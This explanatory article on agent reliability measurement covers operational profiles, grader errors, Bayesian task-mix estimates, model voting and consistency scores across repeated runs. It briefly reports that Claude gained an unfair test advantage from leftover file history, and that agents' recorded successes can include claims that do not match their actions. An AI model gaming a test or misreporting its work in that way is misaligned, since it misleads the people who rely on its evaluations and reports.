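# Why one error rate misleads for AI agents and what should replace it

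## What an agent's error rate measures

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, run in a loop with tools so that it takes a series of actions to complete a task. When a customer asks for a refund, a chatbot writes a reply, while an agent with the right tools can look up the order, check the refund policy, issue the payment and send a confirmation. The agent reads the result of each action before choosing the next. "Agent" has no widely accepted definition, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), but requiring a loop is sensible, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also requires one.

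The software that keeps the model's loop going is called a harness, or sometimes a scaffold. It builds the text that the model reads at each turn, calls the tools and tracks the state of the task. A model cannot work as an agent without a harness, so a test result always reflects both, as explained in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The same model is often more likely to comply with harmful requests as an agent than as a chatbot, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

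### From test runs to a percentage

Developers usually publish an agent's error rate as one number, the share of test tasks it failed. The tasks come from a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a procedure for scoring them. Anthropic calls each attempt at a task a trial, and evaluators run several because the same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. At the end of a trial, a grader checks the outcome, which is the state the agent left behind. For example, if a flight-booking agent writes that it has booked a flight, the grader checks the database for the reservation.

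The error rate is the share of trials the agent fails. If an agent attempts 50 tasks four times each and passes 190 of the 200 trials, its success rate is 95% and its error rate is 5%. This calculation gives each task the same weight, whether customers bring that problem every hour or once a year.

### What "5%" leaves open

The claim that an agent fails 5% of the time is incomplete, first because it leaves out what the 5% is a share of. Reliability engineers treat each demand, meaning one complete request to the system, as one trial. The demand is obvious for a program that sorts emails, but less so for a billing dispute that runs over several messages, an example from *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026). Somebody has to decide where the dispute begins and ends, what the system may carry over from the previous one, and how to count a conversation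 that the customer abandons or the system hands to a person. If an agent passes every hard case to a human, its error rate is near zero when handovers count as successes and high when they don't.

An error rate also depends on the failure criterion, the rule for what counts as failing. Many benchmarks check only the end state. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) applied a stricter rule to runs on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline under a written policy. To succeed, the agent had to reach the right end state, follow the policy, report data accurately, make claims that matched its actions, and attend to what the customer wanted and asked. Between 27% and 78% of the benchmark's recorded successes broke at least one of these requirements. The exact figures are uncertain because the judge, GPT-5, was also one of the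 three models under test. The stricter rule could not have lowered the failure rate, because it only added requirements.

An oracle is the procedure that applies the criterion and decides whether an outcome counts as a failure. It may be a script, a person or another model, and it can wrongly pass or wrongly fail an agent. τ-bench includes some deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, which the agent should refuse. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent returning empty responses passes these tasks. That agent scored 38% on the airline part, ahead of one built on the model GPT-4o. An oracle can also reject correct answers. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results. Anthropic then found faults including a grader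 that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After repairs to the tasks and grading, and with a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%, which cut its error rate from 58% to 5%. Anthropic does not separate the effect of the repairs from that of the new harness.

A little algebra shows why this gets worse as agents improve. Let *f* be the true failure rate, *c* the share of real failures that the oracle catches, and *w* the share of good outcomes that it wrongly fails. Then

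measured failure rate = *f* × *c* + (1 − *f*) × *w*

If an agent's true error rate is 5%, and its grader catches 80% of failures but wrongly fails 3% of good outcomes, the measured error rate is 4% + 2.85% = 6.85%. More than two fifths of the recorded failures are the grader's mistakes, and with the same grader, that share rises as the agent improves.

Recorded passes also need checking. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) took 84 passes on professional tasks and checked whether the benchmark's own grader reproduced the result, whether the answer came from traceable work, whether the agent had reported its result honestly, and whether the score held over five runs. Only 19 (22.6%) met all four conditions. The other 65 answers were not all wrong, because a pass was also excluded if the researchers could not re-run the grader offline or if a repeat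 attempt fell in a different score band.

An error rate also applies only to one version of the model, one harness, one set of tools and instructions, and one environment, and small differences in any of these can change it. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading file history left over from earlier trials, which a real user's system would not contain. Engineers call any difference between the conditions of testing and the conditions of use distribution shift. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) tie a reliability claim to a failure definition, a stated operating envelope and documented evidence, and they treat the evidence as valid only while those conditions stay materially the same.

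Finally, the unit of exposure is the rate's denominator. Suppose an agent works through 100 tasks, taking 2,000 steps and 50 hours in all, and fails five tasks. It fails 5% of tasks, once every 400 steps, and once every ten hours. A reader who sees "0.25%" beside another agent's "5%" may be looking at two identical agents, one measured per step and the other per task. An incident count reported without exposure is worse because, as Pan and colleagues stress, it isn't a rate.

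### The weighted sum

Real users bring a mixture of demands. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, called a quantitative description of how people will use a system its operational profile. In practice it lists the kinds of demand and how often each occurs. The failure rate on one kind of demand, or under one stated set of conditions, is a conditional failure rate. If the kinds don't overlap and together cover everything, then

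overall failure rate = sum over task types of (share of that type) × (failure rate on that type)

This is arithmetic and requires no assumption about how agents work. Zhao gives the most detailed version, for a simple deterministic program, by marking every possible demand 1 if the system fails on it and 0 if it doesn't, multiplying each mark by how often the demand occurs, and adding the results. Grouping the demands by type gives the line above.

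Now take two invented agents. Agent A fails 2% of routine tasks and 30% of unusual ones. Agent B fails 4% of routine tasks and 10% of unusual ones. If 95% of the work is routine, then

- A fails 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 1.9% + 1.5% = 3.4%
- B fails 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 10% = 3.8% + 0.5% = 4.3%

A looks better. With half the work routine, A fails 16% and B 7%.

| Share of routine tasks | A's failure rate | B's failure rate |
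|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| 95% | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| 91% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 80% | 7.6% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 16% | 7% |

The ranking flips where the two error rates are equal. If *r* is the routine share, this happens when 2*r* + 30(1 − *r*) = 4*r* + 10(1 − *r*), which gives 22*r* = 20, so *r* is about 91%. A's error rate nearly quintuples between the second row and the last, even though neither agent has changed.

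The ranking can flip only if each agent is better at one type of task, because an agent that was better at both would win under every mixture. This kind of split occurred in the τ-bench runs of Cao and colleagues, where Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking on shop tasks, 68% to 61%, but lost to it on airline tasks, 40% to 48%.

A single error rate doesn't show the mix of tasks behind it, because the share of each kind of task can't be recovered from the total. It also doesn't show that the failure rate on a given kind of task can rise when the tools, users or wording of requests differ from those in the test. Nor does it show how the risk of failure accumulates over steps. An agent with a small chance of going wrong at each step has more chances to go wrong on a longer task. The rate also leaves out severity, because, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues,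 2026) points out, a formatting slip and a deleted file count as one failure each.

Severity alone can reverse the ranking in the example. When 95% of the work is routine, A has fewer failures than B, but more of them are on unusual tasks. If a failure on an unusual task does more than 1.9 times as much harm as one on a routine task, B does less harm overall.

### Scores, forecasts and two kinds of testing

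A benchmark score summarises an agent's behaviour on chosen tasks under a scoring procedure, while a reliability claim forecasts the agent's probability of failure in future use under stated conditions. Zhao bases his whole argument on this difference, which remains even if every task is flawless and every grade is correct.

Part of the gap is statistical. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards institute, separates benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider population of similar questions). Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. In the earlier case of ten failures in 200 trials, the true rate could plausibly lie between about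 3% and 9% even if all the trials were independent. They aren't, because four attempts at one task tell you little about the next task. Generalized accuracy also covers only questions similar to the benchmark's, and running more trials can't show whether those questions resemble a given user's work.

The rest of the gap arises because people test for different purposes. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability*, distinguish debug testing from operational testing. In debug testing, the tester looks for faults to remove, and so picks the inputs most likely to cause trouble. In operational testing, the tester runs the software on the mix of inputs expected in use and waits for failures. Only operational testing gives a defensible estimate of how often the software will fail, and only if the mix represents actual use. Zhao calls testing for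 that purpose acceptance testing, because it supports a decision about whether to accept the system.

Counting faults is a poor substitute for measuring how often they cause failures. Zhao cites a 1984 study by E. N. Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. A team could therefore spend months fixing a hundred rare faults without users noticing any improvement.

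Many agent benchmarks are closer to a search for faults than to a sample of ordinary use. Anthropic advises developers to begin with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, and to aim tests of new capabilities at things the agent struggles with. This is good advice for improving an agent, but it makes the resulting failure rate a poor guide to how often the agent fails in ordinary use.

A company can use the weighted sum to partly correct for a test whose mix of tasks differs from its own. Suppose a tester runs 100 routine and 100 unusual tasks, and agent A fails two of the routine tasks and 30 of the unusual ones. A's raw failure rate is 16%, against 7% for B, so a leaderboard would rank B first. A company whose work is 95% routine can reweight the same results to 3.4% for A and 4.3% for B, and choose A. To do this, it needs the two conditional rates for each agent and its own operational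 profile, not just the published overall rates. Reweighting also can't supply a rate for a kind of task that nobody tested.

### Where one number is enough

A single error rate can still be useful for comparing two models that attempt the same tasks with the same harness and graders. The difference between their rates is evidence of which is better at those tasks, which may be all a researcher needs to choose which model to develop further.

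An error rate can also reveal regressions. Anthropic recommends regression tests, which are suites of tasks that the agent already handles, with a pass rate close to 100%. If the pass rate drops after an update, something has probably broken. The suite needn't resemble real use, because the team is comparing the agent with its earlier versions on the same tasks.

Some uses are narrow enough for a single error rate. Suppose a company has an agent copy totals from invoices into a ledger, and the invoices always arrive in the same format. The weighted sum then has one term, so the overall rate equals the conditional rate. The company can report that one rate, along with the failure criterion and the uncertainty, as long as the format stays the same.

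## How the mix of tasks changes the figure

A buyer may want to know the failure rate for their own mix of tasks, and also something a rate doesn't directly give, such as the chance of getting through a day's work without a failure. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) deal with both by defining a language model's reliability as the probability that it completes the next *N* tasks without a failure, when the tasks come from a stated operational profile. They call their method for estimating it HIP-LLM.

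Reliability is one minus the failure rate when *N* is 1, and it falls quickly as *N* grows. A system that fails 5% of tasks has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of completing ten in a row and an 8% chance of completing fifty. If a different mix of tasks doubles its failure rate to 10%, its chance of completing ten drops to 35%.

This multiplication works only if the result of one task does not affect the next. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore assume that every task starts in a new chat session, and they exclude agentic workflows, where tasks affect one another through memory or tools. An agent could meet their assumption if each trial were a whole demand and the harness cleared everything between demands.

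### Levels and starting beliefs

HIP-LLM sorts tasks into subdomains, such as basic Python programming, and groups these into domains, such as coding. A domain's success rate is a weighted sum of its subdomains' rates, and the model's overall rate is a weighted sum of its domains' rates. A Python developer can use the subdomain rates, while a vendor may care more about the overall rate.

The levels also determine which test results affect which estimates. Results on basic Python are some guide to results on data-science Python, so the method uses each to adjust the estimate for the other, and it adjusts most where there are few tests. It doesn't make these adjustments between domains, because it assumes that a model's coding results are little guide to its legal work. The assessor chooses the groups, so two assessors can get different estimates from the same tests.

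The method is Bayesian, which means that the assessor starts with a belief about the success rate (a prior) and updates it with the test results. When there is little data, the choice of prior matters, and reasonable people can disagree about it. HIP-LLM therefore produces a range of estimates from a range of priors.

The paper illustrates this with a coin that lands heads three times in ten flips. A prior works like a few imaginary flips added to the real ones. Adding two heads and two tails gives an estimated chance of heads of 5/14, or 36%. If the assessor allows one to three imaginary flips of each kind, the estimate ranges from 4/14 to 6/14, or 29% to 43%. The paper prints 31% to 38%, which is too narrow for the priors it lists. With 300 heads in 1,000 flips, the estimates from these priors would differ by at most 0.2 percentage points.

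An assessor can also express a vague opinion in this form. Suppose she thinks a model gets between 80% and 90% of reasoning tasks right, and would give that opinion as much weight as 30 to 100 test results. She can enter both ranges instead of exact values.

### GPT-4o under three mixes

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried the method on four models, using two coding tests and two reading-comprehension tests. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on BoolQ, which has yes/no questions about short passages, and 55.2% on RACE-H, which has multiple-choice questions at high-school level. It was the best of the four models on BoolQ and the worst on RACE-H. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores were closer together, at 90% on BoolQ and 84% on RACE-H.

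The researchers then kept these results fixed and changed only the assumed share of RACE-H questions in the reading work. The raw scores give these failure rates:

| Share of RACE-H questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.7% | 10.6% |
| 51.7% | 27.6% | 13.1% |
| 90% | 41.2% | 15.4% |

HIP-LLM's ranges moved the same way. They were far apart for GPT-4o but overlapped heavily for Sonnet 4.5. On the raw scores, GPT-4o beats Sonnet 4.5 only if RACE-H questions make up less than about 3% of the work.

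This example demonstrates the arithmetic on an older model, with invented mixes. The 51.7% is RACE-H's share of the questions in the two datasets, and the researchers picked 10% and 90% to see what would happen. GPT-4o's score on RACE-H is also suspiciously low, since the smaller GPT-4o-mini got 82%. The paper's description of its ranges places GPT-4o above Claude Haiku 3.5 on RACE-H, but its table of scores lists GPT-4o at 55% and Claude Haiku 3.5 at 86%. If a fault in prompting or grading caused the low score, the real effect of the mix on GPT-4o would be much smaller.

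The researchers also ran a simulation with a known success rate of 58.6%. With small samples, a simple Bayesian estimate was off by 1.3 points when they took the task mix from dataset sizes and by 0.8 points when they used the true mix. With ten times as much data, the errors were 0.5 and 0.7 points, and the true mix did slightly worse. The two mixes gave almost the same overall rate, so this is a weak test of whether knowing the mix helps.

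### Nine chemicals and three models

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) extends HIP-LLM to a pipeline of agents that looks up the hazard statements for a chemical. One agent finds the substance's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website, another captures the page as images, and a third reads the images and lists the statements. The researchers tested the third agent on saved copies of the pages. An answer passed only if it matched the agency's full list.

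The researchers submitted nine substances ten times each to three versions of this agent, built on GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Server errors removed three of the 270 calls. Two of the substances have a single hazard statement and seven have several. They had no log of real requests, so they specified a mix of 20% single-statement and 80% multi-statement substances.

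The table below shows their results, plus a last column that applies the opposite mix of tasks to the same conditional failure rates. The percentages are ranges of estimated failure rates.

| Model | Failures, single | Failures, several | Range, single | Range, several | 20/80 mix | 80/20 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.1–7.6% | 0.03–2.6% | 0.05–3.6% | 0.1–6.6% |
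| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 0.2–11.5% | 10.2–12.9% | 8.2–12.6% | 2.2–11.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 0.2–13.7% | 42.3–43.7% | 33.9–37.7% | 8.6–19.7% |

Qwen, the weakest model, goes from failing on about 34–38% of requests to about 9–20%. The calculation for the 80/20 mix is

- lower end: 0.8 × 0.16% + 0.2 × 42.34% = 8.6%
- upper end: 0.8 × 13.70% + 0.2 × 43.69% = 19.7%

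The agent's chance of handling ten requests in a row without a failure rises from 1–2% to 11–41%. The model, the prompt and the test results are the same in both cases.

Qwen's range also becomes about three times as wide, from 3.8 to 11.1 percentage points. The 80/20 mix puts most of the weight on single-statement substances, and there were only two of those. Qwen never failed on them, but they account for more than half of the 19.7%. With so few tests, the upper end for these tasks depends mostly on the priors and on Qwen's results elsewhere. In HIP-LLM, failures on the harder substances can raise the estimate for the easier ones, so the three models have different upper ends for single-statement substances although none of them failed on one.

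A company would have trouble applying either mix to its own requests. The researchers sorted substances by the number of statements on the agency's page, which is part of the answer the agent is supposed to find. To sort incoming requests, the company would need a sign of difficulty that it can see before the agent runs. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest molecular size but did not test it.

### Voting among the three models

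Instead of choosing one model, a team could run all three and keep each hazard statement that at least two of them report. Engineers call this triple modular redundancy. Tunctürk and colleagues calculated its failure rate by counting a failure whenever two or more models fail on the same request. If the models fail independently, with rates *a*, *b* and *c*, the chance of this is

*ab* + *ac* + *bc* − 2*abc*

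The formula can overstate the risk when all three models respond. If one model leaves out one statement and another leaves out a different one, each statement still gets two votes.

On multi-statement substances, the lower ends of the models' failure ranges are 0.03% for GPT-5-mini, 10.2% for Gemini and 42.3% for Qwen. With these rates, the formula gives a 4.3% failure rate for the vote, nearly all of it from Gemini and Qwen failing together (10.2% × 42.3%) and outvoting GPT-5-mini. Under the declared 20/80 mix, the vote fails on 3.6–6.2% of requests. This is far better than Qwen and clearly better than Gemini, but GPT-5-mini alone fails on 0.05–3.6%. Voting therefore protects a team that might have picked a bad model, but it has no clear benefit for a team that already knows which model is best.

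With an 80/20 mix, the vote's range is 1.0–4.1% and GPT-5-mini's is 0.1–6.6%, so the vote has the better worst case. This evidence is poor because it comes from the single-statement substances, where no model failed and the upper ends mostly reflect the priors.

The software that counts the votes can fail too. If it fails with probability *v*, and two or more models fail together with probability *F*, then

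failure rate of the whole system = *v* + (1 − *v*) × *F*

Adding models can reduce *F*, but the total cannot fall below *v*. The figures above assume *v* is 0.1%. If *v* were 5%, the system would fail on 8.3–10.8% of requests, which is about as bad as using Gemini alone.

Models may also fail for a shared reason, such as a misleading prompt or a page that is hard to read. Tunctürk and colleagues assigned part of the failure rate of the best model, GPT-5-mini, to causes that defeat all three models at once. Even when they assigned all of it, the vote's range only grew from 3.6–6.2% to 3.6–7.2%. This small increase offers limited reassurance because GPT-5-mini's failure rate is tiny, which keeps the shared part tiny too. The calculation also leaves out causes that affect Gemini and Qwen but not GPT-5-mini. If Qwen failed on every multi-statement request that Gemini failed on, the two would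 fail together about 10% of the time, not 4%. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and they warn against multiplying the reliabilities of such agents.

In the actual runs, the vote failed once in 90 tries and GPT-5-mini never failed. The failure happened after a server error removed Gemini's answer. The rule then required the other two models to agree, but one had left out a statement. The calculation did not include this fallback, so it left out the cause of the only failure the researchers saw.

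Gemini and Qwen never failed together on the multi-statement substances, although about three joint failures would be expected if they failed independently. But all of Gemini's failures were on one substance and all of Qwen's were on three others. If those substances had been picked at random from the seven, there would have been a 4 in 7 chance of no overlap, so the result is weak evidence about whether the models tend to fail together.

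### Counting calls or counting substances

Qwen's 30 failures came from three substances, and it failed all ten runs on each. The estimates above treat these as 30 separate pieces of evidence. For predicting how Qwen would do on other chemicals, three failures out of seven substances is a fairer count.

Tunctürk and colleagues repeated the analysis with substances as the unit, counting a substance as failed if the model failed on most of its runs. They kept the 20/80 mix.

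| | Counting calls | Counting substances |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.05–3.6% | 0.4–33.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8.2–12.6% | 11.9–41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 33.9–37.7% | 32.7–56.4% |
| Vote (calculated) | 3.6–6.2% | 4.8–40.7% |

The models rank in the same order, but even the ranges for the best and worst now overlap slightly. GPT-5-mini's perfect record is weaker evidence when counted over nine substances instead of 90 calls, because nine successes out of nine are compatible with a failure rate of one in three, at least under the more pessimistic priors.

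Even the wider ranges show only how much the average estimate moves when the prior changes. They leave out the uncertainty from the small sample. The researchers also chose the nine substances for convenience, so the set may not resemble the chemicals a company would look up.

### A fixed test and a wider population

Repeating a test gives a more precise estimate of benchmark accuracy, while generalized accuracy, which covers a wider population of tasks, calls for more tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show why with a formula. Suppose an agent attempts *M* tasks *N* times each, and the tasks are a random sample from some wider population. The variance of its average score, a measure of how far the score could be from the population average by chance, is

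(variance between tasks) ÷ *M* + (average variance between attempts at one task) ÷ (*N* × *M*)

More attempts shrink only the second term. That is the only term that matters for a fixed test, so enough attempts can make the score as precise as the team likes. An estimate for the wider population of tasks also includes the first term, which shrinks only when the team adds tasks.

In the paper's example, a simulated agent attempts 20 tasks 20 times each and passes 48% of the attempts. Treating all 400 attempts as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points and the usual 95% interval of about 43% to 53%. The correct standard error for the wider population of tasks is 7.3 points, which gives an interval of 34% to 63%.

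The chemical pipeline is a more extreme case. Qwen failed on the same three of the seven multi-statement substances in every run, so another hundred runs on those seven would probably add no information. Even if the seven count as a random sample, the standard error of its failure rate for other multi-statement substances is about 20 percentage points.

The formula also assumes that the test contains tasks in the same proportions as real requests. Milletarì and Kundu describe an agent that passes one task 20% of the time and another 80% of the time. If the 20% task makes up three quarters of real requests, the agent's true success rate is 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 80% = 35%. A test with one of each task gives 50%, and repeating it makes that estimate more precise but no closer to 35%.

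On a real benchmark, the gaps between kinds of work can be smaller than in this example and still matter. Milletarì and Kundu compared the model Qwen-3.8-27b before and after extra training on Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business tasks. The trained version failed 32% of retail tasks and 46% of consulting tasks. Training cut the failure rate by about nine percentage points overall, but by 14.5 points in banking support and only 3.9 in retail. A retailer that saw only the average would expect more than twice the improvement it was likely to get. The average for one kind of work can also hide losses on individual tasks. In banking support, which improved the most, the pass rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks.

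Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times per problem with each of two prompts. About 80% of the time, a model either passed a problem on all five runs or failed it on all five. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval for new problems by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. By their cost estimates, five runs per problem is the best use of money only if a new problem costs roughly 70 to 90 times as much as a run.

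These were single programs, written at a setting that keeps a model's output fairly consistent. Agents take more steps and may vary more between attempts, in which case repetition would help more, but their intervals need the same care. When Zhou and colleagues pooled all the runs, the interval was about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in their ranking were too close to tell apart.

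*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the NIST report that distinguishes benchmark from generalized accuracy, describes another way to estimate both sources of variation. It uses a generalized linear mixed model, a kind of regression that estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each AI model. For 22 models on three benchmarks, this method usually gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did, but it requires more assumptions.

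The regression can also distinguish between tests with the same average score. In an example from NIST, a group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, one about simple tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table set, the models' results varied less between attempts at the same question but more from one question to the next. A tester with a limited budget should therefore add new questions to the table set first, and has more to gain from repeated attempts on the logic set.

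Adding similar tasks also improves a ranking less than adding varied ones. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks and calculated how well each would preserve the ranking of models under new but similar tasks and other harnesses. They used a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that chance and irrelevant conditions don't affect the ranking. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the score by at most about 0.10, because each benchmark had tried only two or three harnesses. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the score from 0.44 to 0.75. But Hardy and colleagues caution that a result that holds for similar benchmark tasks need not hold in real use. A varied test therefore still needs a source for its task weights.

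### When the mix is unknown

Most companies don't know their mix of tasks, especially before deploying an agent. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also didn't know the mix, so they used dataset sizes instead. They suggest estimating it from usage records or from published reports, such as OpenAI's on how people use ChatGPT. Published averages give a rough starting estimate at best, because one company's requests can differ greatly from the average.

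A company that knows its mix of tasks only roughly can give a range for each share and calculate the failure rate at the extremes. Tunctürk and colleagues did this for the vote, varying the share of single-statement substances from 5% to 35% instead of fixing it at 20%. The table below extends the calculation to the individual models and adds a column for a company that knows nothing about its mix. The table counts calls, so its ranges are still too narrow for new substances.

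| | Exactly 20% | 5% to 35% | Any share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.05–3.6% | 0.03–4.4% | 0.03–7.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8.2–12.6% | 6.7–12.8% | 0.2–12.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 33.9–37.7% | 27.6–42.2% | 0.2–43.7% |
| Vote (calculated) | 3.6–6.2% | 2.9–6.7% | 0.1–6.9% |

Uncertainty about the mix of tasks widens the range more when a model's failure rate varies more between kinds of task. The vote's range widens from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points, so more testing would narrow it more than a better usage log would. Qwen's range widens from 3.8 to 14.6 points, so a better log would help a lot. A 10-point error in the mix of two kinds of task moves the total failure rate by 4 points if their failure rates differ by 40 points, but by only 0.2 points if they differ by 2.

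A company doesn't need to know its mix if it can accept the model's failure rate on the worst kind of task, because the overall rate can't be higher than that. In the reading tests, Sonnet 4.5's raw failure rate is between 10% and 16% whatever the mix, while GPT-4o's can range from 9% to 45%. A buyer who doesn't know the mix therefore has good reason to prefer Sonnet 4.5.

A company can also choose between two agents without knowing their failure rates precisely. In the invented example from the previous section, agent A beats agent B when routine tasks make up more than about 91% of the work. A company that is confident its share of routine tasks is between 93% and 97% can choose A without measuring further. If the share could be anywhere from 85% to 97%, the company should check its records first.

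Records narrow the range. If *m* of *M* logged requests are of one kind, the method that Tunctürk and colleagues propose estimates that kind's share at between

*m* ÷ (*M* + *s*) and (*m* + *s*) ÷ (*M* + *s*)

Here *s* is the number of imaginary requests that represent the assessor's prior. Counting them all as other kinds of task gives the lower figure, and counting them all as this kind gives the upper. With *s* = 2, a log with two single-statement requests out of ten gives a share of 17–33%, and a log with 20 out of 100 gives 19.6–21.6%. The researchers had no log, so they never used the formula on real data.

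That second range is too narrow to use by itself because it allows for different priors but not for chance variation in which 100 requests came in. An ordinary 95% interval for 20 out of 100 is about 13–29%. Both calculations also assume that next month's requests will resemble last month's. Customers may bring an agent harder problems after seeing it handle easy ones, and the old log would then make it look safer than it is.

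A range for the task mix covers only the listed kinds of task. If the pipeline started receiving mixtures of chemicals, which the researchers never tested, even the "any share" column would not apply.

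## The Princeton study of repeated runs and altered conditions

Two agents with the same failure rate on the same tasks can behave very differently. One may fail the same requests every time while the other fails a different set each day, or one may handle a misspelt request that the other can't. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University devised twelve measures of such differences and applied them to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026.

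The Princeton researchers used two benchmarks, each with its own harness. The 165 questions from GAIA require browsing the web, running code or reading files, and each has one short correct answer. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because Cuadron and colleagues (2025) had found errors in the other 24.

According to the paper, each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where the model allowed it. The remaining differences between runs came from sources such as rounding and the load on the provider's servers.

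The researchers then altered the conditions in three ways. They had GPT-4o rewrite every task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They made some tool calls fail, for instance with a timeout or a server error. They also changed the format of tool inputs and outputs, for example changing a departure time from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the run for broken rules.

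### Two agents that both score 80%

Suppose agents C and D each attempt 100 tasks many times, and both succeed 80% of the time. C always solves the same 80 tasks and always fails the other 20. D has an 80% chance of solving any given task on each attempt.

Two common measures separate them. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. For D, pass@5 is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 0.9997, and pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or 0.33.

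| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency, many runs | 1 | 0.36 |
| Outcome consistency, expected from five runs | 1 | 0.49 |

C suits a company that can recognise the 20 tasks it always fails and give them to a person, because C never fails on the rest. D suits a company that can easily check each result and run D again after a failure. If nobody checks and the same request comes in every day, D will get it wrong about one day in five.

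Outcome consistency is the Princeton group's own measure. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs on a task, its consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half the runs succeed. D's true score is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

Five runs make D look steadier than it is. In a small number of runs, the observed share of successes strays from 0.8 by chance, and this raises the squared figure on average. With *K* runs per task,

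expected score = (2*p* − 1)² + 4*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *K*

which for D is 0.36 + 0.64 ÷ 5 = 0.49. With three runs it would be 0.57. A reader can take the inflation out again, because

corrected score = 1 − (1 − measured score) × *K* ÷ (*K* − 1)

The group publishes its results on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website that also explains why the researchers changed this formula. An earlier version gave a task zero if its runs did not all agree, until four readers pointed out the mistake. The researchers chose the new formula to describe the runs they observed, which is fine for a benchmark score, but a company that wants a forecast needs the corrected formula instead.

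The correction is larger than the paper implies, because the tracker's τ-bench figures fit three runs per task instead of five. The tracker's page on an OpenAI model from April 2026, Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, gives a success rate of 79.5%. That matches 62 successes in 78 runs (three per task), but no number of successes in 130 runs (five per task) gives 79.5%. The page also gives an outcome consistency of 0.829, which the correction lowers to 0.74.

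These two figures are enough to work out pass^k for a real agent. With three runs per task, a consistency of 0.829 means GPT-5.5 got the same result every time on 21 tasks and mixed results on five. To reach 62 successes, it must have solved 18 or 19 of the 26 tasks every time and 23 or 24 at least once. Its success rate was 79.5%, but its pass^3 was about 70% and its pass@3 was about 90%.

### The other eleven measures

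All twelve scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Besides outcome consistency, three other scores compare repeated runs. Two of them compare the agent's actions, one by how often it took each type and the other by their order. If an agent searches, reads and edits in one run, but reads, searches and edits in the next, it scores 1 for the mix of actions and 0.33 for their order. The third, resource consistency, measures how much the agent's use of resources such as money, time and model calls varies between runs. GPT-5.5's score of 0.61 on GAIA means that its use of these resources typically varied by about half the average.

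Robustness has three scores, one each for reworded tasks, failing tools and changed formats. Each is a ratio:

robustness = success rate under altered conditions ÷ normal success rate

The researchers cap the ratio at 1, so an agent gets no credit for doing better under altered conditions. The ratio can be converted into a failure rate for a given condition. If an agent normally succeeds 80% of the time and scores 0.9 for rewording, it succeeds on 72% of reworded tasks and fails on 28%.

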